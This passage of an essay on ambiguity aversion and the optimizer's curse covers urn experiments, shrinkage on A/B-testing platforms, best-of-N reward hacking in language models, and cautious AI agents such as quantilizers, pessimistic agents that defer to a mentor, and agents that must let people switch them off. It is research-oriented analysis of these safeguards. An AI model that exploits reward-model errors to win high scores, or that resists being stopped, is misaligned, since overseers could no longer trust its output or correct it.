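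How much ambiguity aversion people show also depends on how they are asked. When participants in *What I Disbelieve* graded how strongly they disbelieved each outcome, only 6.4% showed ambiguity aversion. The paper suggests that the aversion may be a product of particular experimental set-ups. But these participants were reporting beliefs, and someone who believes that two colors are equally likely may still dislike betting on either.

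Binmore and colleagues also report that earlier research found stronger aversion when the known chance of winning was moderate or high. That looks a little like shrinkage, which lowers high estimates but not low ones. However, some studies of losses found that most people preferred the unknown odds, whereas a habit learned from selection should make people avoid them. Someone who picks the cheapest-looking of many contracts will tend to find that it costs more than estimated, and should learn to be wary of poorly known costs.

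### Removing the informed experimenter

If ambiguity aversion comes from dealing with informed opponents, suspicion should strengthen it. Binmore and colleagues cite an experiment by Pulford in which aversion rose significantly after subjects were alerted to possible deceit. In their own experiment, Binmore and colleagues prepared a deck in front of the subjects, and they think this may be one reason they found so little aversion.

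In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen removed the informed party. Each participant sent the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley. Participants could bet on a fair coin or on a symbol, which won if most of the other participants had sent it. The experimenter therefore knew no more about the odds than they did. In 14 of 16 sessions, with 418 people in all, the ambiguous bets were more popular than the coin. Chen then ran a version closer to Ellsberg's, with a draw from a virtual urn that the other participants had filled. In the session he describes in most detail, 63% of the 30 participants bet on the urn.

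These results count against a strong general dislike of unknown odds, but they don't rule out a weak one. Participants usually bet on the symbol they had sent, so they may have expected others to think as they did and put their own chances of winning above 50%. Chen accepts that such confidence could have outweighed a small aversion.

Other attempts to remove suspicion have had mixed results. Chen reports that Li and colleagues (2020) had fellow subjects fill the urn and found no ambiguity aversion. Oechssler and Roomets filled the urn according to how balls bounced down a board of nails, which volunteers had hammered in without knowing why. Most of their subjects were still ambiguity averse, at about the usual rate. Chen suspects that hearing the purpose was to make the contents unpredictable put people off.

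### Known odds that people also dislike

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, let each subject choose which color to bet on, so an experimenter could not profit by filling the urn with the other color. Subjects bet on four urns, each with ten balls, and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The first round had 104 subjects and a prize of 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and the second had 38 subjects and a prize of 20 dollars.

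| Contents of the urn | Mean price, prize of 2 | Mean price, prize of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 red, 5 black | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| Unknown mixture | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| Number of red balls drawn at random from 0 to 10 | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| All red or all black, with equal chances | 0.95 | 7.74 |

On average, subjects valued the unknown urn 17% to 20% below the first. But they also valued the last two urns less than the first, although everyone knew how the experimenter would fill them and the chance of winning was exactly one half. Only 23 of the 142 subjects gave all three urns with known odds the same price, and 22 of those also priced the unknown urn the same as the first. Of the other 119, all but six priced the unknown urn differently from the first.

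Al-Najjar and Weinstein take this as support for the misapplied-habit explanation, reasoning that people who are good at probability can better tell when the habit applies. It could also support a version of the estimation-error account. Someone who can't easily calculate a bet's value has a noisy estimate of it, so they might mark the bet down. However, one of the two common patterns in Halevy's data was to value the all-or-nothing urn least, and its value is easier to calculate than the third urn's.

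An explanation by Halevy and Feltkamp fits this pattern better. In ordinary life, one unknown often affects several outcomes. Suppose a person bets on red for two draws from the same urn, replacing the ball in between. With five balls of each color, they win both bets 25% of the time, one 50% of the time and neither 25% of the time. With the all-or-nothing urn, they win both or neither, with equal chances. The average is the same but the risk is greater, so a risk-averse person will prefer the urn with five of each, and may still prefer it when there is only one draw. This habit is unrelated to selection, but it would protect people against errors that several bets share.

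Later experiments found a weaker connection between ambiguity aversion and failure to multiply probabilities, so the aversion isn't just an arithmetic mistake. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido found that most ambiguity-neutral subjects did not treat two-stage lotteries as equivalent to simple ones with the same overall odds. Almost a quarter of the subjects who did treat them as equivalent were not neutral to ambiguity, and all of these came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the sample. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, found a much stronger connection when the first-stage odds were subjective than when they were known.

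Ambiguity aversion can still lead to plain mistakes. In one variant, a person draws two balls with replacement from an urn and wins if their colors match. The known urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, which gives a 50% chance of winning. Any other mixture gives a higher chance, such as 52% with 60 red balls and 40 blue ones. The unknown urn can therefore never be worse, yet 45% of subjects preferred the known one. Even the cautious maxmin rule never ranks the known urn strictly higher.

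### Comparisons and changes of plan

Fox and Tversky's "comparative ignorance" hypothesis (1995) is that people dislike a bet more when a better-understood bet or a better-informed person reminds them how little they know. In one of their studies, described by Chen, people bet on the future temperature in a familiar city and in an unfamiliar one with a similar climate. Binmore and colleagues report that experiments generally find more aversion when people see an ambiguous bet beside one with known odds than when they see it alone. With a known prior, the right markdown for a noisy estimate is the same whether the bet is seen alone or beside another. The pattern fits more easily with Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein's theory, in *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* (2020), that people avoid a gamble if it makes them dwell on a question they find unpleasant to think about. The theory allows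 them to seek ambiguity when the question is pleasant to think about.

People also seem to judge each choice as it comes. Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) ran a version of Ellsberg's experiment in which subjects choose again after learning something about the ball drawn. Their subjects acted more often in line with consequentialism, which ignores what can no longer happen, than with dynamic consistency, which requires keeping to the original plan. This is what one would expect of a habit, and it exposes people to the reversals that theorists worry about.

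### When a correction would have paid

In many auctions, the object is worth about the same to every bidder, but nobody knows exactly how much. Even if the bidders' estimates are unbiased, the highest tends to be too high, as it does with equally good projects. A perfectly informed bidder who bids the true value therefore rarely wins against others who bid their estimates. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that this bidder beats nine others only if all nine underestimate the value, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

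Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) held auctions of this kind in classrooms. The jar for sale was worth $8.00 and the mean winning bid was $10.01, so winners overpaid by about 25% on average. A general dislike of unknown values should have lowered the bids, but it didn't lower them enough to prevent this loss. The bidder who is least cautious or most overestimates the jar's value wins the auction, so the result doesn't show that the typical student was reckless.

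Denrell and Liu (2012) showed that a similar problem arises when people are chosen by their results. If some results are much less reliable than others, the top performers may be less able than people who did moderately well. Suppose ability is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and results have normal errors, with a standard error of 1 for half the candidates and 4 for the other half. If an employer can't tell the two halves apart, a candidate with a result of 2 has an expected ability of 0.60, while one with a result of 5 has an expected ability of only 0.32, because a 5 almost always comes from the unreliable half. An employer who picks the candidate with the 5 therefore makes the wrong choice, and a dislike of unreliable results can't prevent this unless the employer has some way to tell which results are unreliable.

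The economist Richard Zeckhauser suggests that typical investors are not cautious enough when the other side of a deal knows much more than they do, and too cautious when both sides are equally ignorant.

### Why the origin doesn't settle the matter

These experiments provide evidence that suspicion strengthens ambiguity aversion in some settings, and that comparisons with better-known bets do too. They provide much less evidence about whether people learned the aversion from choosing among noisy estimates, since the urn experiments did not vary how many such estimates people chose from. A direct test would show people how past estimates turned out, then have them choose among two, ten or a hundred options with no opponent involved. People who had learned to correct for selection would mark down high estimates more when the standard errors were larger, but would not mark down poorly known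 options whose estimates were already low.

Even a clear result would not settle whether the aversion is rational. It might reduce people's regret when they choose projects, even if they learned it from dishonest bookmakers. If they learned it from disappointing projects instead, it would still be inappropriate for bets on Ellsberg's urn.

Real people also shouldn't necessarily give up ambiguity aversion just because an ideally rational agent wouldn't have it. In some models of taxation, the ideal system has a top marginal rate of zero, but a government that can't work out the rest of that system may do harm by copying this one feature. Similarly, a person who gives up ambiguity aversion but can't form a reasonable prior may go back to choosing the option with the highest estimate, which can be worse.

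## Tests on learning systems and online experiments

Companies that test changes to their websites choose among many noisy estimates thousands of times, and so do systems that pick the best of many answers from a language model. Researchers can often check afterwards what the chosen option was worth, so both settings can show whether caution leads to better choices, which urn experiments can't.

### Shrinkage on testing platforms

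In an online experiment, or A/B test, a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with users who don't see it. It launches the changes that do well, so their measured gains tend to be too high. Ordinary shrinkage corrects this if true gains follow a normal distribution. But with equal standard errors it cuts every measured gain by the same fraction, so it badly understates the gain from the occasional change that really is exceptional.

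*Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, by researchers at Meta, addresses this by widening the prior for experiments with extreme results. The prior mean is 0, and experiment i gets a prior variance of λ_iτ² instead of τ². The researchers estimate τ from past experiments and set λ_i to its most probable value given the estimate, which makes the prior variance (V² + τ²)/4. Putting this into the shrinkage formula gives a markdown of

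4σ²V/(V² + τ² + 4σ²)

With τ = σ = 1, the two methods subtract the following amounts.

| Estimate | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.38 |

The Meta researchers first simulated experiments and kept those with statistically significant gains. When the assumed prior was correct, ordinary shrinkage was unbiased and no other method did better. Ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction when true effects had very heavy tails, while hybrid shrinkage always beat the uncorrected estimates.

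They then used 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new users. The average gap between the first estimate and the repeat was 1.280 thousandths with no correction, 1.121 with ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 with hybrid shrinkage, which is 21% smaller than with no correction. The repeats also contain errors, so the improvement in estimating the true effects is probably larger. The 2025 version of *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* reports that the uncorrected 90% intervals had 92% coverage, so selection may not have distorted this collection much. The test measures only forecast accuracy. It doesn't show whether Meta would have launched better changes, and it includes no worst-case rule.

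Hybrid shrinkage could make some choices worse. It barely changes the largest estimates, which is sensible only if exceptional effects are more common than exceptional errors. Exceptional effects aren't more common in the raffle with one book and 1,000 widgets. Ordinary shrinkage with m0 = 1 and τ = 2 kept the book well ahead. With the same figures, hybrid shrinkage lowers a typical highest widget estimate only from 14.0 to 10.5 and the book's estimate to 9.6, so the raffle winner takes a widget.

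### Different corrections for different goals

Berman and colleagues also tested which correction suits each of the three quantities they separated: the winner's own value, the best version's value and regret. They simulated experiments that divided 20 to 100 people between two versions of a product, and ran each set-up 20,000 times. Their methods included shrinkage with an estimated prior, several kinds of bootstrap, and cross-fitting. Cross-fitting uses one half of the data to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its value, then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

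The table gives their recommendations. The effect size d is the difference between the two versions' true means, divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes.

| Goal | d = 0 | d = 0.2 to 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased forecast of the winner's value | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| Unbiased estimate of the best version's value | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
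| Low regret | Any method | No correction | No correction |

Cross-fitting gives good forecasts but bad choices, because each choice uses only half the data. With 40 people and d = 0.5, the formula for regret implies that a choice based on the full data is wrong 5.7% of the time, and one based on half the data is wrong 13.2% of the time. Shrinkage can also fail to separate the versions when there are only two. If their estimates differ by less than about 1.4 standard errors, the estimated τ is zero and both versions get the same value.

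Berman and colleagues ran another simulation using figures from Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. In this simulation, 82% of changes had no effect, and 5,700 visitors were split evenly among two to ten versions. Shrinkage had the smallest squared error when there were few versions, but bootstrap corrections overtook it as the number grew. The uncorrected estimates had the lowest regret throughout. The simulation did not include a lower confidence bound, but standard errors are nearly equal when groups are the same size, so choosing by the bound would almost always have led to the same version as choosing by the uncorrected estimates.

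Data from a live product provide a rough check on such forecasts. For the mental-health chatbot described earlier, the shrinkage estimate of the total gain was 13.2%, less than half the measured gain. Zhu and colleagues report that, in separate data on all the chatbot's users, the share who returned the next day rose by 13.7% over the same period. They don't treat this as confirmation, because the product was also changing in other ways.

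### How more candidates can make the choice worse

Testing platforms usually compare a few options with similar standard errors, so a correction has little chance of improving the choice. Best-of-N selection is a harder case, in which a language model writes N answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Researchers train the reward model to predict quality, often from people's judgements, but its predictions contain errors.

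Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that the true quality of the chosen answer first rises with N and then falls, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result. The fall goes beyond the basic optimizer's curse, in which the winner's true value still rises with N if the errors are normal and equal in size.

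To see how quality can fall, suppose 10% of a model's answers are worth 0.9 and 89% are worth 0.5, and the reward model scores all of these correctly. The other 1% are worth 0, but the reward model gives them a perfect score of 1.

| N | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The reward model is right about 99% of answers, and its average squared error is only 0.01. When the system chooses among ten answers, it usually picks a good one, because the ten rarely include a worthless answer that the model overrates. A set of 500 almost always includes such an answer, and the system picks it.

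Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this can happen at any level of accuracy. If the reward model's average squared error is ε², the regret of best-of-N can grow roughly in proportion to ε√N, because one answer in N could be overrated by ε√N without raising the average squared error above ε².

### Ensembles of reward models

An early remedy was to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tried three ways of doing this: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and taking the average minus a multiple of the variance between the models' scores. Taking the lowest score is a form of maxmin, with the reward models as the set of possibilities. Subtracting the variance resembles the smooth model's penalty for normally distributed errors.

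The average gives little protection against an overrated answer, since one member's extreme score can raise it. The lowest score protects against one as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. The variance penalty has the fault described in the section on dominance. If three members score one answer 1, 1 and 1 and another 2, 2 and 8, every member scores the second answer higher. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives the first answer 1 and the second 0, so the rule picks the first.

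Ensembles help, as the title of their paper says, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded later in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", because the members can all make the same mistakes. This problem grows with the correlation between the members' errors. Suppose five members have errors with a standard deviation of σ and a pairwise correlation of 0.75. Their scores for an answer then differ from one another with a standard deviation of only 0.5σ, while the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.89σ. Adding more members would never bring the standard deviation of the average's error below 0.87σ. A penalty based on disagreement doesn't respond to the shared part of the error, which is the larger part here.

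None of the three combinations shrinks scores towards a prior mean, so these experiments don't show whether using the lowest score works better than a Bayesian correction.

Pessimism had already become standard practice in learning from fixed data, where a system must choose its behaviour from records of past actions and can't try anything new. An overrated action then stays overrated, because no trial exposes the mistake. Data on human preferences between answers is often fixed too. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) follows Coste and colleagues in using the lowest reward from an ensemble, and builds the ensemble's members from different parts of the preference data. Splitting the data can expose random errors, but if the people who supplied the preferences favoured long answers throughout, every member will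 overrate long answers.

### Limiting how far selection can go

Huang and colleagues propose a rule that needs only one reward model. It limits how much selection can raise the probability of any answer. Let π(y) be the probability that the language model writes answer y, r(y) the score that the reward model gives it, and p(y) the probability that the system returns it. The rule chooses p to maximise

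E_p[r] − βD

where D, the chi-squared divergence, is half the average of (p/π − 1)² over the model's usual answers. A larger β keeps p closer to π. The solution is

p(y) = π(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

with the threshold λ set so that the probabilities add up to one. In practice, the system draws N answers to estimate λ. It then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ.

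This rule has the same form as variational preferences, with uncertainty about the rewards in place of uncertainty about the odds. It can be derived from a game in which an adversary can lower the reward of each answer y by e(y), but incurs a penalty of 1/(2β) times the average of e² over the model's usual answers. The adversary's best choice is e = βp/π, which lowers the reward most for the answers whose probability selection raises by the largest factor. The lowered expected reward plus the penalty is then E_p[r] − βD − β/2. The last term is constant, so maximising this sum over p is the same as maximising E_p[r] − βD.

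In the example above, β = 0.1 makes the system return a worthless answer about 6% of the time, however large N is, and the average true value is 0.65. Best-of-N reaches an average of 0.70 at its best N, about 15, so β = 0.1 is too cautious. With β = 0.045, the average rises to 0.80. With β = 0.001, the system returns almost only worthless answers. The rule therefore removes the need to choose N carefully, but someone still has to choose β.

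Huang and colleagues compared their rule with best-of-N on several tasks, including a set of grade-school maths problems called GSM8K. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while that of their rule didn't fall. So at large N, their rule improved the choice itself as well as the forecast. They didn't compare it with a Bayesian rule.

Someone who had checked enough answers in the example would know that every answer with a perfect score is worthless. They would give those answers a posterior mean of zero, choose among the rest, and get close to 0.9 at large N. No general limit on selection can match that, but this approach requires knowing how scores relate to quality at the top of the range, where checked answers are scarce.

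### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the rule of Huang and colleagues is too conservative and rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They return to lower confidence bounds, measuring uncertainty separately for each answer. They train a small network, on typical answers only, to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they use its error as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward score and picks the answer with the highest result.

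They tested this on answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, with N from 1 to 512. They trained the network only on GSM8K questions but also tested it on harder maths problems (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
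| Reward score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

In these results, the penalty improves the choice, and it helps most where best-of-N does worst. On GSM8K, the penalised rule beats best-of-N even when N is set to its best value. This is some of the strongest experimental evidence that subtracting a penalty can help.

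However, the penalty probably does not work by correcting for estimation error. On the two harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward score and picked the most familiar answer. A lower confidence bound makes sense only if the estimate is informative. Familiar answers seem to be correct more often, partly because they follow the formatting instructions. The reward model ranked one long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 although it lacked the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

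Yu and colleagues also found that networks that predicted the representations more accurately tended to select worse answers because, they explain, such networks predict even unusual answers well. The prediction error is therefore better described as a second piece of evidence about quality than as an ordinary standard error. A Bayesian would combine this evidence with the reward score, but their main comparison doesn't include a Bayesian rule that combines the two.

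### Errors that a filter misses

Khattar and colleagues studied the same problem in simulated robots. A control model proposes N short sequences of movements, and a checking program, the verifier, simulates each one and scores it for progress and safety. The researchers added errors to the verifier so they could compare its scores with those of an accurate one. They used 60 tasks, ten runs of each, and N from 1 to 75.

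On average, more candidates still helped a little. The robot safely finished 43.8% of runs with one candidate and 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% with an accurate verifier. But safe completion fell in particular groups of tasks, including one that involved working near people. There, with a verifier that exaggerated the arm's response to commands, it fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues chose such groups because they showed the effect, so these results don't represent the typical task.

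Rejecting every movement that the verifier predicts to be unsafe, then choosing the best of the rest, failed more often when there were more candidates. When Khattar and colleagues applied this filter to saved decisions, it let through an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. Any rule that relies only on the verifier's predictions has this weakness, including one that takes the worst case over a set of predictions that all contain the same error.

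Choosing at random among high-scoring candidates, with higher scores more likely to be chosen, worked somewhat better than picking the top score. At the best setting for each kind of error, it raised safe completion by 4.3, 4.4 and 1.3 percentage points. Adjusting the weights on safety and progress helped greatly in the group near people but made results worse under another kind of verifier error. Khattar and colleagues did not test a lower confidence bound or a Bayesian rule.

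### A Bayesian rule against cautious tests

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. A language model writes four new versions of its own instructions and scores them on a small set of questions. If the best new version scores well enough, it replaces the current one. The process repeats about 20 times with the same questions. Hu and Tang checked the results on 600 other questions.

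They compared several standards for "well enough". The greedy rule accepts any measured gain. A significance test accepts a gain only if it is large relative to its standard error, much as if a lower confidence bound had to exceed zero. A third rule picks the best version on half the questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The Bayesian rule accepts a version if the posterior mean of its gain is positive, using a prior from earlier runs. For independent normal errors, the shrinkage formula turns this into a threshold:

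V > −m0σ²/τ²

The Bayesian threshold depends heavily on whether new versions are usually better or worse. Suppose the standard error is 8 percentage points, which is realistic for 16 questions, and τ is 5. If new versions are 5 points worse on average, the threshold is 12.8 points, close to the 13.2 that a significance test at the 5% level requires. If they are 10 points better on average, the threshold is −25.6 points, and the significance test is far too strict.

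Hu and Tang's loops go through both situations. On TREC, a task of sorting questions into types, at least 75% of first rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instructions, but across all their tasks only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements. A fixed degree of caution can't suit both the first round and the later ones. This probably explains why the significance test ended 7.4 points below the greedy rule on TREC with a smaller model and 12.3 points below with a larger one.

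The Bayesian rule didn't win either. With 16 questions, it ended 2.1 points below the greedy rule on average (standard error 1.1), and the rule that split the questions ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). The prior was part of the problem, since the Bayesian rule did worst on GSM8K, where the prior came from a single earlier run. Reusing the questions may also have made the greedy rule more cautious than it looks, because a version that scores high by luck on 16 questions is hard for later versions to beat. On single decisions with fresh questions, carefully set thresholds did improve the choice, mainly by accepting fewer changes.

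The forecasts were much worse than the choices. With 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the other 600, and with 256 questions it was 1 to 5 points higher. Shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement of the loops' gains, but on individual tasks the corrected gain was still off by up to 8.5 points. All four candidates share part of their error because they are scored on the same questions and compared with the same current version. Comparing them with one another can't reveal this shared error, but new data can. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 new questions removed the bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

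These loops always compared four candidates per round, so they don't show how the rules would compare as N grows. None of these studies tested maxmin, the smooth model, multiplier preferences and shrinkage on the same candidates. A fair test would need candidates whose errors differ in size, a wide range of N and a way to check true values. Yu and colleagues' set-up has all three. Researchers could use checked answers to the training questions to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, given its reward score and unfamiliarity. They could then compare the answer most likely to be correct with the answers the penalised rules choose. Any advantage of the penalties should appear on new kinds of question, where the relationship estimated from the training questions may no longer hold.

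## Which rule suits a cautious AI agent choosing among many plans?

An AI agent that makes its own plans faces a harder version of the company's problem. The company compares perhaps a hundred projects, whereas the agent may search millions of plans for one that scores well. The scores usually all come from one imperfect model of the world, so a single error in that model can inflate many of them at once. Some plans could also do irreversible damage. However, the agent usually has the advantage of a safe default, such as doing nothing or asking a person, whose value it knows fairly well.

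### Search that seeks out errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, named this problem Goodhart's Curse. The name combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Yudkowsky claims that an agent that strongly optimizes an approximation of what people value will tend to pick outcomes where the approximation is too high.

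In one example, an agent compares ten plans. Five are worth 10 each, and the agent estimates their values with a standard error of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the standard error of their estimates is 100. If the errors are normal and independent and the agent chooses the plan with the highest estimate, it picks a bad plan about 90% of the time. Its choice is worth about −17 on average, compared with −5 for a random choice.

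Shrinkage would prevent this if the agent knew the standard errors and had a reasonable prior. But searching many plans also favors those whose standard errors the agent has underestimated. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 equally good plans and believes that every standard error is 1, but ten of them are really 5. It will pick one of those ten about 95% of the time. Neither shrinkage nor a lower confidence bound changes this, because both treat the 1,000 estimates as equally reliable.

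The goal itself can also be wrong. Suppose designers define human values by some feature of the brain, and the definition is wrong. The agent will be unsure what people value until it has studied enough brains. After that it will be certain, so a rule that makes it cautious only when uncertain will no longer restrain it.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies goals that leave out something valuable. In one example, the value of the world is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. The highest possible total is about 6.6, reached when x and y are equal. An agent that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. This makes the world worse if it started with 3 of each, but slightly better if it started with 2 of each. The example has no random error, so a penalty based on standard errors would have no effect.

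Neth discusses a remedy called "chill optimization", in which people let the agent pursue its goal until things get worse, then stop it and look for a better goal. This requires people to notice the decline in time and the agent to let them switch it off. It doesn't help against sudden, irreversible harm.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers need a limit on how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that training never produces exactly the intended goal, and that nobody can find in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. Their argument supports having a limit but doesn't establish where it should be. It also doesn't show that stronger optimisation must eventually do harm, since more selection makes outcomes worse only with some kinds of error.

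### A penalty that grows with the search

In *Approximate Bayesian Reasoning*, Roger Dearnaley proposes ranking plans by a lower confidence bound that becomes stricter as the number of plans grows. If the plans are all close contenders with independent normal errors, he suggests subtracting two standard errors from each plan's estimated value when comparing about 40 plans, and five when comparing about 200,000.

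These two figures meet different standards. If the plans are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 2.2 standard errors with 40 plans and about 4.5 with 200,000. Subtracting two standard errors is therefore about right for forecasting the chosen plan's value when there are 40 plans. Subtracting five is closer to a joint guarantee, since it gives a 94% chance that none of the 200,000 lower bounds is too high. With 40 plans, subtracting about three would give the same chance.

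Dearnaley recognises that many plans have no chance of winning. He suggests drawing error bars around every estimate, counting the plans whose bars overlap with the leader's, recalculating the penalty for that smaller number and repeating. This prevents the menu dependence in the earlier example, where 98 hopeless projects changed the choice between two good ones. Plans whose bars overlap with the leader's still affect the penalty, so withdrawing some of them can reverse the order of the rest.

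He also points out that plans with shared errors shouldn't count as separate draws, and proposes that the number of uncertain hypotheses roughly limits the number of draws. This limit can be too low. Suppose a model has ten independent errors, and each plan's error is a weighted sum of them with a standard deviation of σ. If the agent can choose among all such weightings, the highest error averages 3.1σ, about the same as for 600 independent plans and twice as much as for ten. Adding more plans of this kind can't raise the average above 3.1σ. When one model produces all the estimates, the number of ways the model can be wrong matters more than the number of plans.

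To illustrate the case for caution, Dearnaley compares plan A, which is almost certainly worth 1, with plan B, which has a 1% chance of being worth −1,000,000,000 and a 99% chance of being worth 10,000,002. He gives B's average as about 1.98, but it is about −99,998, so even an agent that maximises the average would choose A. The example works if the good outcome is worth 10,101,012, which makes B's average about 1.9. If the true chance of the bad outcome were then higher than 1% by only one in a billion, A would have the higher average.

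An agent that uses a very strict lower bound picks A. Dearnaley adds that the agent should look for a cheap, safe way to find out more about B, and a Bayesian would agree. If a test could reveal which outcome B would have, the agent could choose B only when the outcome was good, and would average about 10 million. Even an agent with no aversion to ambiguity should therefore be willing to pay almost 10 million for the test.

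Shrinkage can matter even for a single bet, although Dearnaley argues that the distinction between risk and ambiguity matters only when there are many options, because a single bet involves no selection among errors. With a prior mean of 0 and τ = 1, a plan with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 2 is worth 0.4 on average, so the agent should prefer a default worth 0.5. As Dearnaley says, the agent needs to know how unreliable its estimate is, but only to calculate this posterior mean.

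### The worst of the plausible world models

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) consider the worst case over whole models of the world. Their idealised agent has a prior over a countable set of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models, from most to least probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then finds the policy whose worst expected reward over those models is highest.

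The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior. It defers if the mentor's value in that world would be sufficiently higher than the agent's own worst-case value, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. For any event E, a model could match the true world until E happens and then give zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If β is high enough to include the model, any policy that is certain to cause E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then either do something else or defer to the mentor.

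The chance that the agent ever breaks this precedent is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the model in which E is disastrous. The designers don't have to describe E or recognise it as bad. But if that model has a prior probability of one in 100,000, reducing the bound to 1% requires β to be 0.9999999. With β that high, the agent also has to consider many other models of similar probability, including ones in which harmless new events are disastrous. The theorem applies equally to beneficial events, such as the first use of a new medicine.

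The mentor prevents this caution from paralysing the agent. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the first more than half the time.

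As with maxmin over priors, selection can't make the forecast too high as long as the true model is in the agent's set. But these results assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and calculating the policy is feasible only for very simple sets of models. The set also changes as evidence arrives, so the agent can abandon its plans, as explained in the section on dynamic consistency.

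### Sampling from trusted plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the search itself. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of the proposal, describes an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and would do so even if it caused a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, perhaps those that human traders would make. It ranks them by estimated value and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

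With q = 1%, the quantilizer picks any particular plan with at most 100 times its probability under the trusted distribution. If that distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a disastrous plan, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000, even if the value estimates rank every disastrous plan first. *When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's further proof that quantilizing achieves the highest average estimate of any rule within the same limit. It therefore has the best guaranteed value if all the designers know about hidden harm is its average under the trusted distribution.

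The guarantee assumes that the effects missing from the estimates are only harmful. If large hidden benefits and harms cancel out in the trusted distribution, the top 1% could contain the harms without the benefits. The guarantee also applies only when the agent chooses among whole plans. An agent that instead chooses ten steps in turn, each from the top 10% of what a person might do next, can be 10 billion times as likely as a person to carry out a particular sequence.

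In the best-of-N example from the previous section, 1% of answers were worthless but had perfect scores. A quantilizer with q = 11% draws from these and the 10% that really were best, and gets an average value of 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 from Huang and colleagues' rule with a well-chosen β. With q = 1%, the quantilizer returns only worthless answers, so someone still has to choose the right q.

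Gordon Worley objects that milder optimisation weakens the optimizer's curse without removing it. He is right about the forecast. If τ = σ = 1 and the prior mean is 0, the top 1% of plans by estimate have an average estimate of 3.8 and an average true value of 1.9. The overestimate stays at 1.9 however many plans the agent considers, and shrinkage would remove it. The plan with the highest estimate out of a million has, on average, an estimate of 6.9 and a true value of 3.4. With well-behaved errors like these, the quantilizer gives up nearly half the available value for protection it doesn't need.

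### Infra-Bayesian agents

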